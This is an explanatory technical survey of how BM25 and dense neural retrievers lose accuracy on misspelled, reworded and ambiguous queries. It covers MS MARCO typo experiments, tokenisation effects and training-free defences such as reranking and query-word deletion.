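# How lexical and neural retrievers fail under typos, paraphrase and ambiguous queries, and which defences work without retraining

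## How lexical and dense retrievers match a query to documents

Information retrieval is the study of how to find the documents in a large collection that meet a person's request, called the query. A document can be a web page, an encyclopedia passage, a song title or a code file, and a collection may hold from a few thousand documents to billions. The retriever is the component that searches the whole collection and selects a short list of candidates. Web search engines use retrievers, as do systems for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes its answer from retrieved documents.

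Lexical retrievers compare the words in the query with the words in each document. Their standard scoring formula is BM25, which was developed at City University in London in the 1980s and 1990s and is still the usual baseline. Dense retrievers are neural networks that turn the query and each document into a vector, a list of numbers, and compare the vectors. The two kinds fail on different queries because they compute scores differently.

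### Why a miss at this stage is usually final

A retriever has to be fast, so most search systems work in two steps. The retriever cuts the collection down to perhaps 100 or 1,000 candidates, and then a reranker, a slower and more accurate model, reorders them. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical modern reranker. A language model reads the query and one document together, and the score is the probability of the answer "yes" (relevant) rather than "no". The model must run once per document, which is practical for a hundred documents but not for millions.

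A reranker can only reorder the documents it receives. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) proves this formally for recommendation systems, where the "documents" are products. On a dataset of Amazon films, the top 100 candidates contained the right item for 2.95% of users. No reranking of those candidates could therefore average more than 0.0295 on a scale where 1 is a perfect top ten.

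Text search has the same ceiling. In *OBLIQ-IR*, Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) built a retriever for queries whose answers share a hidden property rather than a topic, such as maths problems that can be solved with the same proof technique. On the maths task, its top 100 results held 41% of the relevant documents. Reranking those 100 with a 27-billion-parameter language model raised the quality of the top ten from 0.140 to 0.171 on the same kind of scale, but the share of relevant documents in the 100 stayed at 41% because reranking only changes their order.

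When the first stage finds the right result more often, reranking can correct many of its ranking errors. *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not* (2026) used BM25 to match requests in Korean and English to 70 actions on a device. For the requests it classes as mismatched, BM25 ranked the right action first 51.2% of the time and in the top five 81.9% of the time. A language model choosing among those five picked the right action for 77.7% of the requests, close to the 81.9% limit set by BM25's top five.

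A reranker can usually score only the documents that the first retrieval found, which *Reproducing Adaptive Reranking for Reasoning-Intensive IR* (2026) calls the "bounded recall" problem. Some methods address this by adding what is in effect a second round of retrieval. They build a graph linking similar documents in advance, and when the reranker scores a document highly, they add its neighbours in the graph to the candidates. *Guiding Retrieval using LLM-based Listwise Rankers* (2025) reports that its version, SlideGar, overcomes the problem with little overhead. These methods still can't reach the right document if the first list contains nothing near it in the graph.

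### BM25: counting words and weighting the rare ones

BM25 treats a document as a bag of words. It uses which words occur and how often, and ignores their order. An inverted index, which lists for every word the documents that contain it, makes the lookup quick. The score of a document D for a query Q is a sum over the query's words t:

BM25(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) × [ f × (k1 + 1) ] / [ f + k1 × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg) ]

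IDF(t) = ln( 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )

Here f is the term frequency, the number of times t occurs in D. L is the length of D in words, and Lavg is the average length in the collection. N is the number of documents, and n is the number that contain t. An engineer chooses the constants k1 and b; *Off the Beaten Path* (2016) uses this version of the formula with the common values k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

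Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rare words more weight. Suppose that in a collection of 1,000 documents, 20 contain "ontario" and 100 contain "party". The IDF of "ontario" is ln(1 + 980.5/20.5), about 3.89, and the IDF of "party" is ln(1 + 900.5/100.5), about 2.30. If a document of average length contains each word once, the fraction in the formula is 2.2/2.2 = 1 for both, so the document's score for the query "ontario party" is 3.89 + 2.30 = 6.19.

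The fraction does two other jobs. It makes repetition pay less and less: in a document of average length, a second occurrence of a word lifts the fraction from 1 to 1.375, and no number of occurrences can lift it past k1 + 1 = 2.2. A smaller k1 flattens the curve sooner. The fraction also corrects for length, since a long document contains more words of every kind by chance. With b = 0 the correction is off, and with b = 1 it is at full strength. A few documents from the same imaginary collection show the effects:

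| "ontario" occurs | "party" occurs | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| once | once | average | 6.19 |
| once | once | twice the average | 4.39 |
| 3 times | never | average | 6.11 |
| 4 times | never | average | 6.58 |
| never | never | any | 0 |

BM25 adds up a score for each query word a document contains, but doesn't require the document to contain them all. Enough occurrences of a rare word can therefore outweigh a missing common one. For a two-word query that includes "Ontario", a page about the province's lakes that repeats the name four times can outrank a page that contains both words.

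Published formulas differ slightly. *BM25S* (Lù, 2024), a fast software implementation, leaves out the factor (k1 + 1), as does the widely used search library Lucene. Omitting it would divide every score in the table by 2.2 and leave the order unchanged. *Improving BM25 Code Retrieval Under Fixed Generic Tokenization* (Radha and Goktas, 2026) starts from the older IDF without the "1 +", which is negative for a word that occurs in more than half the documents. The choice of variant hardly matters in practice. Lù found that five variants with the same settings averaged between 0.395 and 0.399 on the top-ten scale used above, across the 15 datasets of BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks from different fields. The settings matter more. Changing k1 to 0.9 and b to 0.4 raised the score of Lucene's version from 0.332 to 0.442 on Touché-2020, a dataset of arguments, and lowered it from 0.487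 to 0.408 on ArguAna, another argument dataset.

### Dense retrievers: one vector per text

A dense retriever splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network called an encoder turns each token into a vector that also depends on the tokens around it. Pooling then reduces these vectors to one for the whole text. Some models average them, while BERT-type models, the standard language encoders of around 2020, often take the vector of a special marker at the start. The retriever compares the query's vector with a document's by the dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results) or by cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1.

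Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, set the pattern that most later systems follow. They cut English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and used two BERT networks, one for questions and one for passages, each turning a text into a vector of 768 numbers. The passage vectors do not depend on the question, so the system computes them once and stores them. At search time it only encodes the question and looks up the nearest stored vectors, which makes dense retrieval fast enough for millions of documents. However, the encoder must compress each passage without access to the question, whereas a reranker processes the two together.

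The encoders learn from examples by contrastive training. Each example pairs a question q with a passage p+ that answers it, and sets them against passages that do not, the negatives. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make this loss small:

loss = −ln( e^sim(q, p+) / [ e^sim(q, p+) + Σ e^sim(q, p−) ] )

where sim is the dot product and the sum runs over the negatives p−. The loss shrinks as the right passage's similarity rises above the others. Karpukhin and colleagues got most of their negatives for free, by using the correct passages of the other questions in a batch of 128. They added one hard negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranked high although it lacked the answer. A thousand training questions were enough to beat BM25 on their development data.

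Newer dense retrievers often use a large language model as the encoder. In such a model, each token's vector usually reflects only that token and those before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. Zhang and colleagues therefore append an end marker and use its vector, which has 1,024 to 4,096 entries depending on model size. They also put a short instruction describing the search task before the query. They first trained their models on about 150 million text pairs written by another language model.

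Both generations learn their similarity function only from the training pairs. The loss does not require two texts that share a rare word, or a query and its misspelled version, to end up close together.

### Vocabulary mismatch

Vocabulary mismatch occurs when a relevant document uses different words from the query. For example, a person may search for "car" when the best document uses only "automobile". In the BM25 formula, f is then 0 for "car", which makes the numerator 0, so the word adds nothing to the document's score. BM25 does not account for the two words having the same meaning. Stemming, which cuts words to a common root before indexing, helps match "car" with "cars" but not with synonyms.

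A dense retriever can do better because its training pairs include many questions and answers that word the same thing differently. Suppose an encoder that uses two-entry vectors has learned to place the query "car" at (0.8, 0.6), a document about automobiles at (0.6, 0.8) and one about carrots at (0.8, −0.6). The query's dot products with the two documents are 0.96 and 0.28, so the automobile document ranks first even though it shares no words with the query. Karpukhin and colleagues give a fuller example, in which a sentence about an actor who played "the villain Sauron" answers the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" BM25 can still match the film's title in that sentence, but thousands of other passages match it too.

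Vocabulary mismatch harms a lexical first stage more for some queries than for others. The harm is severe when searchers describe a half-remembered film or book and have forgotten the words that would identify it. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026) ran BM25 on such queries after a language model had rewritten them. The right item was among the first 1,000 results for only 63% of the queries, and the neural rerankers later in the pipeline could not recover the rest.

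Learned sparse retrievers combine elements of both designs. A neural model assigns weights to terms in a fixed vocabulary, including terms missing from the text, so a document about automobiles can get some weight on "car". Because most weights are zero, an ordinary inverted index can store and search the result. SPLADE is the best-known example.

On clean queries, dense retrievers now beat lexical ones by a wide margin, but not on every dataset. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) compared BM25 with eight dense retrievers. On MS MARCO, a large set of real questions to the Bing search engine, BM25 scored 0.218 and the dense retrievers scored between 0.314 and 0.460. On Touché-2020, BM25 scored 0.444 and the best dense retriever scored 0.357. Karpukhin and colleagues had earlier found that BM25 also won on SQuAD, a set of questions that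 people wrote while looking at the passage, often repeating its words.

A single vector also has limits that better training does not remove. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many dimensions a vector needs so that, for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query can return exactly that set with a given score margin. Each set needs its own query vector, these vectors must keep a minimum distance from one another, and a space with a given number of dimensions can hold only so many of them. For sets of 100 out of a million documents, with a margin of 0.2, vectors need at least 425 dimensions. In practice, vectors need more dimensions than the lower bound. For all pairs out of 100 documents, the bound is 4, but vectors that the researchers optimised directly on the answers needed about 18.

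The LIMIT test uses sentences as plain as "Jon likes apples", with queries such as "who likes apples?". *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest single-vector models find under 10% of the relevant documents in their first 20 results on LIMIT, while BM25 finds over 95%. The task requires only exact word matching. Results like these are a good reason to run lexical and dense searches together and merge what they find, as some deployed systems do.

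### How researchers score a retriever

Four measures recur in this field, and a single example can illustrate them. A retriever places a query's two relevant documents at ranks 2 and 5. When a user mistypes the query, the document at rank 2 falls to rank 4 and the other drops out of the top ten.

Recall@k is the share of the relevant documents that appear among the first k results. For example, if all the relevant documents are in the first ten results and half of them drop out, recall@10 falls from 1 to 0.5. Recall@k limits how well a reranker can do, because a reranker only reorders the results it receives.

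MRR@10, the mean reciprocal rank, is the average over all queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, or 0 if the top ten contains none. Our single query contributes 1/2 before the typo and 1/4 after it. The second relevant document does not affect MRR@10, so the metric suits questions with one right answer.

nDCG@10 is the top-ten scale in the results above. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit to relevant documents placed higher. In the simplest case, where a document is either relevant or not, one at rank r earns 1/log2(r + 1), and the total is divided by the total for a perfect ranking. Before the typo the two documents earn 0.631 + 0.387 = 1.018. A perfect ranking, with both at the top, would earn 1 + 0.631 = 1.631, so nDCG@10 is 0.624. After the typo it is 0.431/1.631 = 0.264.

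The drop rate is the percentage of the original score that a retriever loses when the query changes: (original − changed)/original × 100. Here it is (0.624 − 0.264)/0.624, or about 58%, for nDCG@10 and 50% for MRR@10, so a drop rate is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used. It also doesn't show the original score. A retriever that falls from 0.60 to 0.48 has twice the drop rate of one that falls from 0.30 to 0.27, but it still scores much higher on the changed queries.

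### What can go wrong, and what counts as a defence without retraining

The term "bad query" covers several different problems. In a misspelled query, the string is wrong but a human reader can tell which word was intended. Li and colleagues give the example "who is the leader of the ontario pc paryt". BM25 loses whatever "party" would have added to a document's score, and a dense retriever receives different tokens. A reworded query, or query variation, expresses the same information need in other words, and the main danger is vocabulary mismatch. Automatic rewording can be clumsy, as when one of Li and colleagues' synonym replacements turned "when did the apple iphone se come out" into "when did the apple iphone se arriving out".

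An ambiguous query has more than one plausible meaning. For example, "Mercury" may refer to the planet, the metal or the singer. An underspecified query has one meaning but leaves out details needed to tell which documents are relevant. "Who won the election", for instance, omits the country and year. Correcting the wording cannot resolve either problem, because the query lacks the necessary information.

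In corpus poisoning, someone adds passages to the collection so that the retriever returns them for queries they do not answer. The query may be perfect, and a defence has to target the documents because the fault is there.

A training-free defence protects a retriever, at search time or in the index, without changing its weights. It may correct the query's spelling or add words to it, run several searches and fuse their results into one ranking, alter the index, or filter out suspicious passages. The tools that do this can themselves be trained models, such as a language model that rewrites queries. Fine-tuning the retriever, as Abdalla and colleagues did, does not count. The distinction matters in practice because a new document encoder makes every stored vector useless, so the whole collection must be encoded again.

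Changes to the index can take very little compute. For code search, where the rarest words are often function names, Radha and Goktas replaced the logarithm in the IDF with a function that rises faster for rare words. On 182,440 documents of Go code, this raised nDCG@10 from 0.258 to 0.448, with a setting computed from the collection alone. Rescaling the index took about a tenth of a second. The change did not improve results on three collections of ordinary text.

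The method of Clavié and colleagues is a borderline case of working without retraining. They freeze a dense retriever, train a small additional network that breaks its token vectors into about 33,000 features, and run BM25 over those features as if they were words. The method fits the definition because the retriever's weights don't change, but anyone adopting it still has to train the additional network, which takes under two hours on one GPU.

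## The MS MARCO experiments on one mistyped letter

In *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking* (2021), Shengyao Zhuang and Guido Zuccon of the University of Queensland found that a single typing error in a query cut the MRR@10 of both BM25 and a dense retriever by more than a third. In *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers* (2022), they traced the dense retriever's loss to the way it splits words into tokens.

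These early results come from BERT-era models, and Li and colleagues found that today's LLM-based retrievers handle misspellings better. The explanation still matters because newer models also split text into tokens before processing it.

### Making the typos

Both papers search MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages with its 6,980 development queries, which average about six words. Almost none of these queries contains a spelling mistake, probably because the creators of the dataset removed most of them. Zhuang and Zuccon therefore made their own, with five operations from TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for altering text:

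| Operation | Effect | "search typo" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Random insertion | adds a random letter | search tyapo |
| Random deletion | removes a letter | search tpo |
| Random substitution | replaces a letter with a random one | search type |
| Neighbour swap | exchanges two letters that stand side by side | search tyop |
| Keyboard substitution | replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard | search typi |

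Each query received one typo. In 2021 it could fall in any word of more than three letters. In 2022 the word needed at least three letters and could not be a stopword, a very common word such as "the" that indicates little about a query's topic. Five queries had no suitable word, which left 6,975. Zhuang and Zuccon then repeated the procedure ten times with new random choices and averaged the results, so that the scores would depend less on which words had typos. Every misspelled query kept the relevance judgements of its original.

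The stopword rule makes the test harder. In "when did the apple iphone se come out", the 2021 procedure could misspell "when", which hardly matters to a search. Standard stopword lists contain "when", so the 2022 procedure would misspell a word like "apple" or "iphone" instead. BM25 had an MRR@10 of 0.187 on the clean queries in both papers, but typos cut it by 36% in the 2021 paper and 49% in the 2022 paper. The stopword rule is the most likely reason for the difference.

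In *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) distinguish synthetic misspellings like these from natural ones found in real text. Synthetic misspellings give researchers thousands of query pairs that differ only in the typo, so any change in score must come from the typo. But a program that picks among the operations at random won't reproduce the mix of errors people make. Zhuang and Zuccon acknowledged this and also collected 60 real misspelled queries.

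Later researchers kept the procedure. *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024) repeats the typo generation ten times in the same way. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) uses TextAttack to simulate keyboard typos in 10% or 25% of a query's words, again leaving stopwords unchanged.

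### What the typo does to BM25

The imaginary collection of 1,000 documents from the BM25 example shows the lexical failure. Suppose the user types "ontario paryt" instead of "ontario party". No document contains "paryt", so only "ontario" still contributes to the scores:

| "ontario" occurs | "party" occurs | Length | Score for "ontario party" | Score for "ontario paryt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| once | once | average | 6.19 | 3.89 |
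| once | once | twice the average | 4.39 | 2.76 |
| once | never | average | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 3 times | never | average | 6.11 | 6.11 |
| never | 3 times | average | 3.61 | 0 |

The best document's score falls from 6.19 to 3.89. It now ties with any page of average length that mentions Ontario once in passing, and scores far below a page that repeats the name three times. The longer document with both words now ranks below pages that never mention a party.

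A typo in the rarer word does more damage. If the user mistypes "ontario" and spells "party" correctly, the best document's score drops to 2.30. More documents also match the remaining word, because 100 contain "party" and only 20 contain "ontario".

Sometimes the mistyped word does match something. Substituting one letter turns "typo" into "type", and BM25 then favours documents about types. A misspelling that also occurs in the collection can be worse. If a single document of average length contained "paryt" once, the word's IDF would be ln(1 + 999.5/1.5), or 6.50. That document would rank first for "ontario paryt" even if it had nothing to do with Ontario, because the formula gives rare words a high weight, including misspellings.

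### What the typo does to a dense retriever

BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, has a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces. It keeps a word in the vocabulary as one token and breaks any other word into pieces that are in the vocabulary. Before 2021, this gave reason to hope that it would protect dense retrievers from typos. BM25 gets nothing from the typo "paryt", whereas a BERT encoder at least receives pieces that spell it out.

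WordPiece keeps "information" as a single token but splits "infromation" into "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion". BERT learned an input vector for each piece from the other words that contain it, and these vectors are nothing like the one for "information". The encoder would have to recover the intended word from them, and ordinary retrieval training doesn't train it to do this.

Zhuang and Zuccon counted how many tokens differ between each clean query and its misspelled version. Two tokens differed in 42% of the pairs and three in 35%. The rest split about equally between one token and four or more, and no pair had identical tokens. The clean queries average seven tokens, so a difference of two or three means one wrong letter changed 29% to 43% of the input. Only one token differs when the typo produces another word in the vocabulary, such as "apply" for "apple".

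They then encoded both versions of each query with a plain BERT retriever and compared the two vectors by cosine similarity. Even one changed token lowered the retriever's MRR. As the number of changed tokens rose from one to five, the vectors became less similar and MRR fell further. Too few queries had six or seven changed tokens to measure the effect reliably.

The pattern is consistent with broken tokens causing the loss, but it is only a correlation. Words that break into many pieces may also be longer or more specific than average, and a typo in such a word might hurt retrieval more however the model splits it. Separating the two explanations requires a model that does not use word pieces, such as the one in a 2026 experiment described below.

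### Scores with and without the typo

The 2022 experiments compare BM25 with three dense retrievers that had no special training on misspelled queries. The plain BERT retriever largely follows the design of Karpukhin and colleagues. ANCE has the same basic structure, but its training repeatedly uses the current version of the model to find new hard negatives. TCT-ColBERTv2 learns from the scores of a stronger model.

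| Retriever | MRR@10, clean | MRR@10, one typo | Drop rate | Recall@1000, clean | Recall@1000, one typo | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.187 | 0.095 | 49% | 0.857 | 0.611 | 29% |
| Plain BERT | 0.325 | 0.136 | 58% | 0.953 | 0.688 | 28% |
| ANCE | 0.330 | 0.200 | 39% | 0.959 | 0.803 | 16% |
| TCT-ColBERTv2 | 0.358 | 0.199 | 44% | 0.969 | 0.806 | 17% |

The 2022 paper states that dense retrievers are "more sensitive" to typos than BM25. This claim comes from the 2021 experiment, in which the dense retriever lost 52% of its MRR@10 and BM25 lost 36%. The newer figures support it only in part, because plain BERT loses a larger share of its MRR@10 than BM25, but ANCE and TCT-ColBERTv2 lose a smaller share. On recall@1000, plain BERT and BM25 are practically equal.

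The results were similar on two smaller query sets with more thorough relevance judgements, from the TREC Deep Learning evaluations of 2019 and 2020. BM25 lost 48% of its nDCG@10 on the 2019 set and 40% on the 2020 set. Plain BERT lost 51% and 49%, ANCE 31% and 28%, and TCT-ColBERTv2 38% and 32%.

All three dense retrievers lost more MRR@10 in absolute terms than BM25 (0.130 to 0.189, against 0.092), but they started from much higher scores and still beat BM25 on the misspelled queries. ANCE scored higher on the misspelled queries (0.200) than BM25 did on the clean ones (0.187). Sending the misspelled queries to BM25 instead of a dense retriever would have made the results worse.

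The claim that dense retrievers are more sensitive to typos is therefore too broad, even for models of that generation. Zhuang and Zuccon did not test why ANCE and TCT-ColBERTv2 are more robust to typos than plain BERT. Both use more elaborate training, which may help them represent the rest of the query better when one word is mistyped.

Learned sparse retrievers, like dense retrievers, start from a neural model's encoding of the tokens. In *Robustness of Neural Rankers to Typos*, Zhuang, Mao and Zuccon (2022) found that both are very sensitive to misspelled queries.

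The kind of typo made little difference. In the 2021 experiment, the dense retriever lost 48% of its MRR@10 after deletions and 53% to 54% after each of the other four operations. BM25 lost 33% to 37%.

Individual queries varied far more. The typo improved the dense retriever's result for about 300 of them, usually because it was in an unimportant word. The largest losses came when the typo was in a word central to the query. The dense retriever did not rank the relevant passage in its top 1,000 for "sydeny climate", one of the few genuine misspellings in the MS MARCO queries.

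#### Reranking a longer list

A reranker can recover some of the ranking quality lost to typos without any change to the retriever. In 2021 Zhuang and Zuccon added a BERT reranker after their dense retriever, which raised MRR@10 on misspelled queries from 0.141 to 0.250. The combination reached 0.379 when both models received clean queries.

*Noise-Robust Dense Retrieval via Contrastive Alignment Post Training* (2023) found that typos in queries reduced retrieval accuracy on MS MARCO from 71% to 41%. For anyone who cannot retrain, it recommends retrieving a longer list and letting a reranker sort it. Recall limits how much this can help. With one typo in the query, 1,000 candidates from plain BERT contain only 69% of the relevant passages, while 1,000 from ANCE contain 80%.

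### Which misspelled words do most harm

The variation between queries may depend on which words are misspelled. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022) tested this in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* by controlling where the typos went. They trained a BERT retriever following Karpukhin and colleagues and misspelled each eligible word with 20% probability, so a query could contain several typos or none. Besides random and keyboard errors, they used a dictionary of common human misspellings, such as "comittee" for "committee".

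The test had three versions. In the first, any word could have a typo; in the second, any word except a stopword could. In the third, typos could appear only in phrases that the question shares with its relevant passage, such as "president of the united states" in "Who was the president of the united states during wwi?" These phrases are usually names of people, places or organisations.

| Where the typos fall | MRR@10, MS MARCO | Recall@1000, MS MARCO | Answer in top 5, Natural Questions |
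|---|---|---|---|
| No typos | 0.281 | 0.934 | 67.3% |
| Any word | 0.151 | 0.740 | 49.5% |
| Non-stopwords | 0.118 | 0.662 | 40.6% |
| Phrases shared with the passage | 0.105 | 0.597 | 38.9% |

On both MS MARCO and Natural Questions, a set of Google queries that Wikipedia can answer, the loss is larger when the typos fall on words that identify the topic. On MS MARCO, MRR@10 drops by 46% when the typos are in random words and by 63% when they are in shared phrases. Two studies of "typos in queries" may therefore measure quite different things, depending on which words each procedure could misspell.

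How rare a word is in the training data explains part of the difference. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas grouped the MS MARCO queries by how often the misspelled word appeared in the training questions and found that retrieval quality dropped significantly as the word became less frequent. Typos in names hurt retrieval most because the names in new queries are often rare or absent in the training questions.

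BM25 has a similar weakness for a different reason, since it gives rare words the highest IDF. Lexical and dense retrievers therefore tend to be hurt by the same typos. This makes fusion less useful, because combining two searches helps most when one succeeds where the other fails.

#### Deleting the misspelled word

If the tokenizer splits a misspelled word into meaningless pieces, removing the word before encoding the query might work better. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas tried this with their original retriever, without retraining it. They measured a word's importance as its share of the query's total IDF. In the query "ontario party" from the BM25 example, "ontario" would have an importance of 3.89/6.19, or 63%.

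Deleting the misspelled word worked very well when its importance was low, but became much less effective as importance rose, until keeping the word gave better results. So the encoder does recover some information from the misspelled word's tokens. Some typos leave most of the original tokens intact. For example, WordPiece splits "robustness" into "robust" and "ness", and the misspelling "robustnessd" gives the same two tokens followed by "d". An error at the end of a word that is already split can be almost harmless, while an error in the middle of a common word such as "information" destroys its only token.

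### Tokenisation in newer models

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) later tested the tokenisation explanation on a wider range of models. They compared character noise, which replaces characters with random ones at a fixed rate, with word dropout, which deletes whole words at a fixed rate. They measured the effect on the input by token-edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the clean sequence into the damaged one, divided by the clean length.

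At a rate of 10%, character noise gave a distance of 0.72 for BERT's WordPiece, and word dropout gave 0.09. Across five tokenizers, the distance for character noise was 6 to 10 times that for word dropout. Part of this gap comes from the set-up, because changing 10% of characters gives a five-letter word a 41% chance of containing at least one error, whereas word dropout removes only one word in ten. The difference per edit is smaller. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and deleting one word altered 1.0 to 1.7. The per-character figure is close to the two or three tokens that Zhuang and Zuccon found in most of their queries.

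On SciFact, one of the BEIR datasets, nine embedding models kept 56% to 77% of their nDCG@10 when 10% of the characters in the queries were wrong, and 92% to 97% when 10% of the words were missing. The character errors affected several times as many words, so these results don't show that a misspelled word is worse than a missing one. This level of character noise is also far harsher than the single typo in the MS MARCO tests.

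The most direct evidence on the cause of the MS MARCO losses comes from CANINE, an encoder that treats every character as a token and so has no word pieces to break. Tao and colleagues gave CANINE and three word-piece encoders the same contrastive training and tested how well they judged the similarity of two sentences. With 10% character noise, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, while the others kept 49% to 55%. With word dropout, all four kept between 85% and 90%. CANINE's advantage under character noise suggests that broken word pieces contribute to the MS MARCO losses, beyond any effect of long or specific words.

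The number of changed tokens only partly explains an edit's effect, however. When a deleted word and a changed character produced the same token-edit distance, the deletion moved the text's vector about three times as far. Among the nine embedding models, character noise disrupted GTR-T5's tokenization the most, with a distance of 0.86, yet GTR-T5 lost quality the most slowly. How the network processes the altered tokens therefore matters too.

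The tokenizers of LLM-based retrievers break misspelled words almost as badly as BERT's does, so these retrievers' better results probably come from how the language model processes the pieces. With 10% character noise, Tao and colleagues measured distances of 0.66 for Qwen2.5's tokenizer and 0.69 for Llama's, against 0.72 for BERT's WordPiece. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the tokenizers of four language models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5, and found that keyboard typos fragment the input two to three times as much as added filler words at the same rate.

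### Errors in the documents

Documents contain misspellings too, especially when their text comes from scanned pages. An error in a document should usually do less harm than one in the query, because it affects only that document's score instead of every document's, and the document may spell the word correctly elsewhere. If an average-length document contains "party" twice and one occurrence has a typo, the fraction in the BM25 formula falls from 1.375 to 1, so the document keeps 73% of the word's contribution to its score.

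*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) tested retrieval with much heavier damage, using 18 altered versions of every document in the BEIR datasets. Six versions have filler text inserted and six have a passage removed. The other six come from shuffling the sentences, shuffling the words, adding or removing negations, deleting every tenth character, capitalising a quarter of the letters at random, and replacing letters with digits, so that "ontario" becomes "0nt4r10". Only the character deletion closely resembles ordinary typing errors.

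The SAGE retrieval score is the harmonic mean, over the 18 alterations, of the share of its clean nDCG@10 that a retriever keeps. A harmonic mean gives great weight to the worst result, so the score reflects the worst failures more than the typical loss. A retriever that kept its full score under 17 alterations and 1.7% under the eighteenth would get only 0.24.

A second difficulty is that the enlarged collection contains both the original documents and their altered copies, and Goel and colleagues do not state whether a copy of a relevant document counts as relevant. If it does not, a retriever loses points for ranking a damaged copy close to its original. BM25 would be especially affected, because it ignores word order and gives a document and its shuffled copy identical scores.

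With those reservations, the retrievers rank in the same order as on misspelled MS MARCO queries. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the best of five commercial embedding models, scored 0.457. The weakest of the five scored 0.389, and BM25 scored 0.240.

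## Eight current retrievers tested on reworded queries

People who want the same information rarely type the same words, and many of the differences are not spelling mistakes. Li and colleagues tested eight dense retrievers on queries that were misspelled, reordered, altered by one synonym, paraphrased, or stripped of stopwords. On MS MARCO, a misspelling lowered nDCG@10 by only 6% to 12% for the general-purpose LLM-based retrievers. A synonym lowered it by 22% to 27% for every model.

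### Where the five changes come from

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021) derived the five changes from queries that people had written for a dataset called UQV100. Crowd workers read a short backstory, such as one about somebody thinking of buying a Raspberry Pi computer, and typed the query they would use. Each backstory produced 57.7 different queries on average, even after spelling correction.

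Penha and colleagues compared pairs of queries written for the same backstory and labelled how they differed. About 33% of the differences were paraphrases, such as "cures for a bald spot" and "cures for baldness". Another 18% were switches between a full question and a string of keywords, and 6% were changes in word order. The remaining 43% changed what the query asked for, as with "what types of spiders can bite you while gardening" and "signs of spider bite". The researchers excluded this group and added misspellings, which spelling correction had removed from the data. Tests built on their work therefore cover only part of the variation among real users.

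They then wrote ten programs that make such changes and ran them on 243 queries from the TREC Deep Learning 2019 dataset and ANTIQUE, a set of open-ended questions. The seven systems were BM25, BM25 with query expansion, and five neural rerankers applied to BM25's top 100 results. On changed queries that kept their meaning, nDCG@10 fell by 20.6% for TREC and 19.2% for ANTIQUE. When BM25 received the original query and only the reranker received the changed one, the average loss was 9%, so more than half of the loss came from the first stage.

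None of those systems used a dense retriever to find its candidates. Hagen, Scells and Potthast (2024) repeated the study in *Revisiting Query Variation Robustness of Transformer Models* with models that encode queries and documents separately, including the early LLM-based retriever E5-Mistral. They found the same weaknesses, but to a lesser extent.

### The models and the changes

Two of the eight retrievers in the 2026 study, Contriever and BGE-M3, are BERT-style encoders with 110 million and 561 million parameters. Qwen3, Linq and GTE are general-purpose retrievers built on LLMs. They have 7 to 8 billion parameters and receive a short instruction along with the query. ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed are also LLM-based, but their developers trained them for searches that require reasoning, such as finding the theorem that solves a maths problem.

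Li and colleagues used MS MARCO, Natural Questions (NQ), HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two Wikipedia passages, and FiQA, a set of questions about finance. Their examples of the changes come from NQ:

| Change | Original query | Method | Changed query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | who is the leader of the ontario pc party | one letter error in one word | who is the leader of the ontario pc paryt |
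| Changed word order | who plays the doc in back to the future | two random words trade places | who back the doc in plays to the future |
| Synonym | when did the apple iphone se come out | another word replaces one non-stopword | when did the apple iphone se arriving out |
| Paraphrase | why does king from tekken wear a mask | a model rewrites the query | Why the King of Tekken Wears a Mask |
| Stopword removal | where does the donkey talk in the bible | all stopwords go | donkey talk bible |

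The program takes the synonym from either WordNet, a database of word meanings, or a set of word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together. For the paraphrase, it either translates the query into another language and back or uses a language model trained on pairs of similar questions. Where there are two methods, the program picks one at random for each query. Li and colleagues ran every test with five random seeds and averaged the drop rates.

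### Typos and synonyms on MS MARCO

The models differ most on misspellings. The last column below applies each drop rate to the clean score:

| Retriever | nDCG@10, clean | Drop rate, misspelling | nDCG@10 with the typo, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.407 | 42% | 0.24 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.384 | 17% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3, Linq, GTE | 0.437 to 0.460 | 6% to 12% | 0.38 to 0.43 |
| DIVER | 0.314 | 27% | 0.23 |
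| ReasonEmbed | 0.323 | 27% | 0.24 |

Contriever has by far the worst drop rate, but its score with the typo is level with those of DIVER and ReasonEmbed because it scores higher on the clean queries. Every retriever in the table scores higher with the typo than BM25 does on the clean queries (0.218).

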